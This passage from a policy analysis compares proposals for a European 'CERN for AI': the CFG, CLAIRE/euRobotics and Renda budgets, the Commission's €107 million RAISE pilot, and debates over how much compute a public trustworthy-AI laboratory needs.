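CFG's €31.5 billion estimate is at the low end of the €25 billion to €110 billion range that CFG gives for similar proposals. Two of the largest proposals come from groups of European researchers and from CEPS, a Brussels think tank.

In *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), CLAIRE and euRobotics ask for €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029. CLAIRE is a network of AI laboratories, and euRobotics represents the robotics industry and its researchers. The two groups want Europe to have trustworthy alternatives to foreign generative AI by the end of the decade, including systems that can safely control robots. A central site would provide computing, carefully selected data, facilities for experiments and tests, and expert staff. Researchers would work there for a fixed time and then return to a wider network of AI centres in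 their own countries.

According to the proposal, €16.7 billion a year is about 10% of the EU budget, 12 times CERN's budget and 73% of NASA's. The proposal does not price the computers, staff or test facilities, so a reader cannot tell how much the central site would cost without the network.

*Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2024) proposes combining several earlier plans at a cost of €100 billion to €120 billion over seven years. The aim is for European science, industry and public services to be using advanced, trustworthy AI by 2035. The money would help fund nearly everything this needs, including chips, fast networks, data, research, skills and guidance on the EU's AI law. Member states and private foundations could share the cost with the EU.

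| Proposal | Total | Period | Yearly equivalent | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | €31.5 billion | 3 years | €10.5 billion | One laboratory with its own computing |
| CLAIRE and euRobotics | €100 billion | 6 years | €16.7 billion | A central site within a network of centres |
| Renda | €100–120 billion | 7 years | €14–17 billion | A programme covering the whole AI supply chain |

The larger proposals have three to four times the total budget of CFG's, but cost only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as much per year. Keeping CFG's laboratory open for seven years would cost €58.6 billion, leaving €41 billion to €61 billion of Renda's budget for everything else.

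Neither of the larger sums is a bottom-up estimate. Renda calls the price an order of magnitude and writes that "none of this is clear" about the initiative's exact aims, justification, organisation and timetable. The same paper includes two smaller plans that cost €10 billion each: an open European language model in three sizes and a fund to build public digital infrastructure.

The researchers also have an interest in the outcome, since members of CLAIRE and euRobotics would probably receive a large share of the money. An article on the website illuminem attacks the €100 billion as a "public subsidy lifeline" and calls the two groups lobbying organisations. This interest is a good reason to ask for a detailed budget, but it does not show that the figure is too high.

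### RAISE, the Commission's €107 million pilot

The European Commission has started a much smaller project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). The Commission intends it to fulfil von der Leyen's 2024 promise of a "CERN for AI", according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025). The pilot began in November 2025 as a "virtual institute" with €107 million from Horizon Europe, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025). That is about 0.3% of CFG's total. At CFG's rate of €500,000 per person per year, it would employ 71 people for three years, with no money left for computers.

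The money will go out mainly through grant competitions. Science|Business lists these amounts:

- €30 million for large AI models in fields such as materials science and climate change
- €32 million to automate laboratories
- €30 million for a network of doctoral students
- €28 million for research networks in materials, agriculture and environmental science
- €3 million for a secretariat

The amounts add up to €123 million, not €107 million. Some of the money may come from outside the pilot's budget, or the plans may have changed between announcements. A month earlier, EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) had described five topics worth about €100 million. The €27.8 million competition for research networks had closed by 2026, according to Welcomeurope's *HORIZON EUROPE*.

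Most of these grants would help scientists in other fields use AI. The "Science for AI" part, which supports research on AI itself, is closest to CFG's proposal. DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* lists a €17 million competition for a "Science for AI" pilot. CFG's minimum for foundational research is about 450 times that amount.

In June 2026 RAISE was still in its pilot phase and was looking for members of an academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). Some projects may not start until 2028 or 2029. The Commission plans to expand RAISE in the research programme that begins in 2028, and to add a project on forms of AI beyond large language models.

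Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes a yearly report on the AI industry, told Science|Business that EU investments in AI are "perpetually 10-100 times too small". If RAISE were a hundred times as large, it would cost €10.7 billion, almost exactly what CFG's laboratory would cost for one year.

CLAIRE's successor, CAIRNE, objects to the name as well as the size. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens argue that neither RAISE nor the gigafactories follow the CERN model. CERN has a treaty that gives it stable funding for decades, is independent of companies and of any single government, and brings people and equipment together in one place. RAISE has no physical institute and depends on EU programmes with fixed end dates. CFG's laboratory would not fully meet their definition either, because Hoos and Irgens want only public funding and CFG would accept private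 partners.

In a 2025 submission to the Commission, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) suggested that RAISE could host the research side of a "CERN for AI" and become the main user of the public share of gigafactory computing. RAISE could start earlier with existing EU machines and rented chips. The staff and other operations in CFG's estimate would alone cost €5.5 billion over three years, about 51 times the pilot's budget. But the public computing planned for the first phase of the gigafactories is about 2% of the laboratory's planned capacity, assuming one B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s.

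### Whether existing centres would be enough

Some people in European research policy doubted that the EU needed a new institution. In Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), Koski advised the EU against "reinventing the wheel" and argued that EuroHPC already provided a solid basis.

Juijn and colleagues at CFG had tried to answer this the year before by counting AI chips. They found about 32,000 in EuroHPC's supercomputers, most of them from older generations, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. They also argued that spreading machines across many countries makes them much less useful for training a large model. EU rules would have limited a single AI Factory to about 5,000 GB200s.

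That count left out Germany's JUPITER and came before the gigafactory plan, so it is out of date. CFG's argument about concentration still holds for training frontier models, but it matters much less for a portfolio of smaller experiments, which can run in different places.

### Whether trustworthy AI needs parity

CFG wants Europe to pursue 3 to 10 neglected lines of research rather than copy American companies, which Juijn and colleagues accept "will continue to have access to superior infrastructure". Examples of such research include systems with mathematically proven limits, models that combine learning with formal reasoning, and tools for understanding what happens inside a model. Reddel and Pataki think a public laboratory could quickly overtake the companies in trustworthy AI, because the companies invest far more in making models capable than in making them safe.

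If that is right, the laboratory needs more computing than the companies devote to safety, but not as much as they have in total. The Centre for Future Generations puts safety research at about 2% of the AI industry's research and development budget. At 2%, OpenAI would spend $1 billion of its 2026 compute budget on safety.

Juijn and colleagues give three reasons for wanting more computing power. Almost any promising method will have to work in large models before it is useful, pursuing several lines of research at once takes more chips than pursuing one, and good researchers go where computing power is available. They also think some safety research has become compute-intensive, especially work on the inner workings of models. In their view, a small laboratory would produce inferior models that few people used, so it could achieve less per euro than a large one. They illustrate this with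 a graph of returns against investment that uses invented numbers.

The arguments about talent and testing at scale are good reasons not to build a very small laboratory. The Institute for Progress budgeted compute at only 8% of staff and overhead costs for the American testing centre, which would be far too little for a laboratory that also trained models. But the three reasons do not justify 200,000 superchips. A laboratory could test whether a method works in large models without training the largest one in the world, and it could fine-tune open models instead of starting from scratch. CFG itself wanted to rely more on open models if they stayed competitive with closed ones.

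A laboratory with 20,000 superchips and 1,000 staff would cost about €4.4 billion over three years at CFG's prices, assuming €300 million for other operations. It would cost almost €1.5 billion a year, about a seventh as much as the original proposal but still more than the hypothetical $1 billion for safety at OpenAI. It would have about four times JUPITER's capacity. However, its researchers could not train models that rival the best commercial ones, so they would need the companies' permission to study those models in depth.
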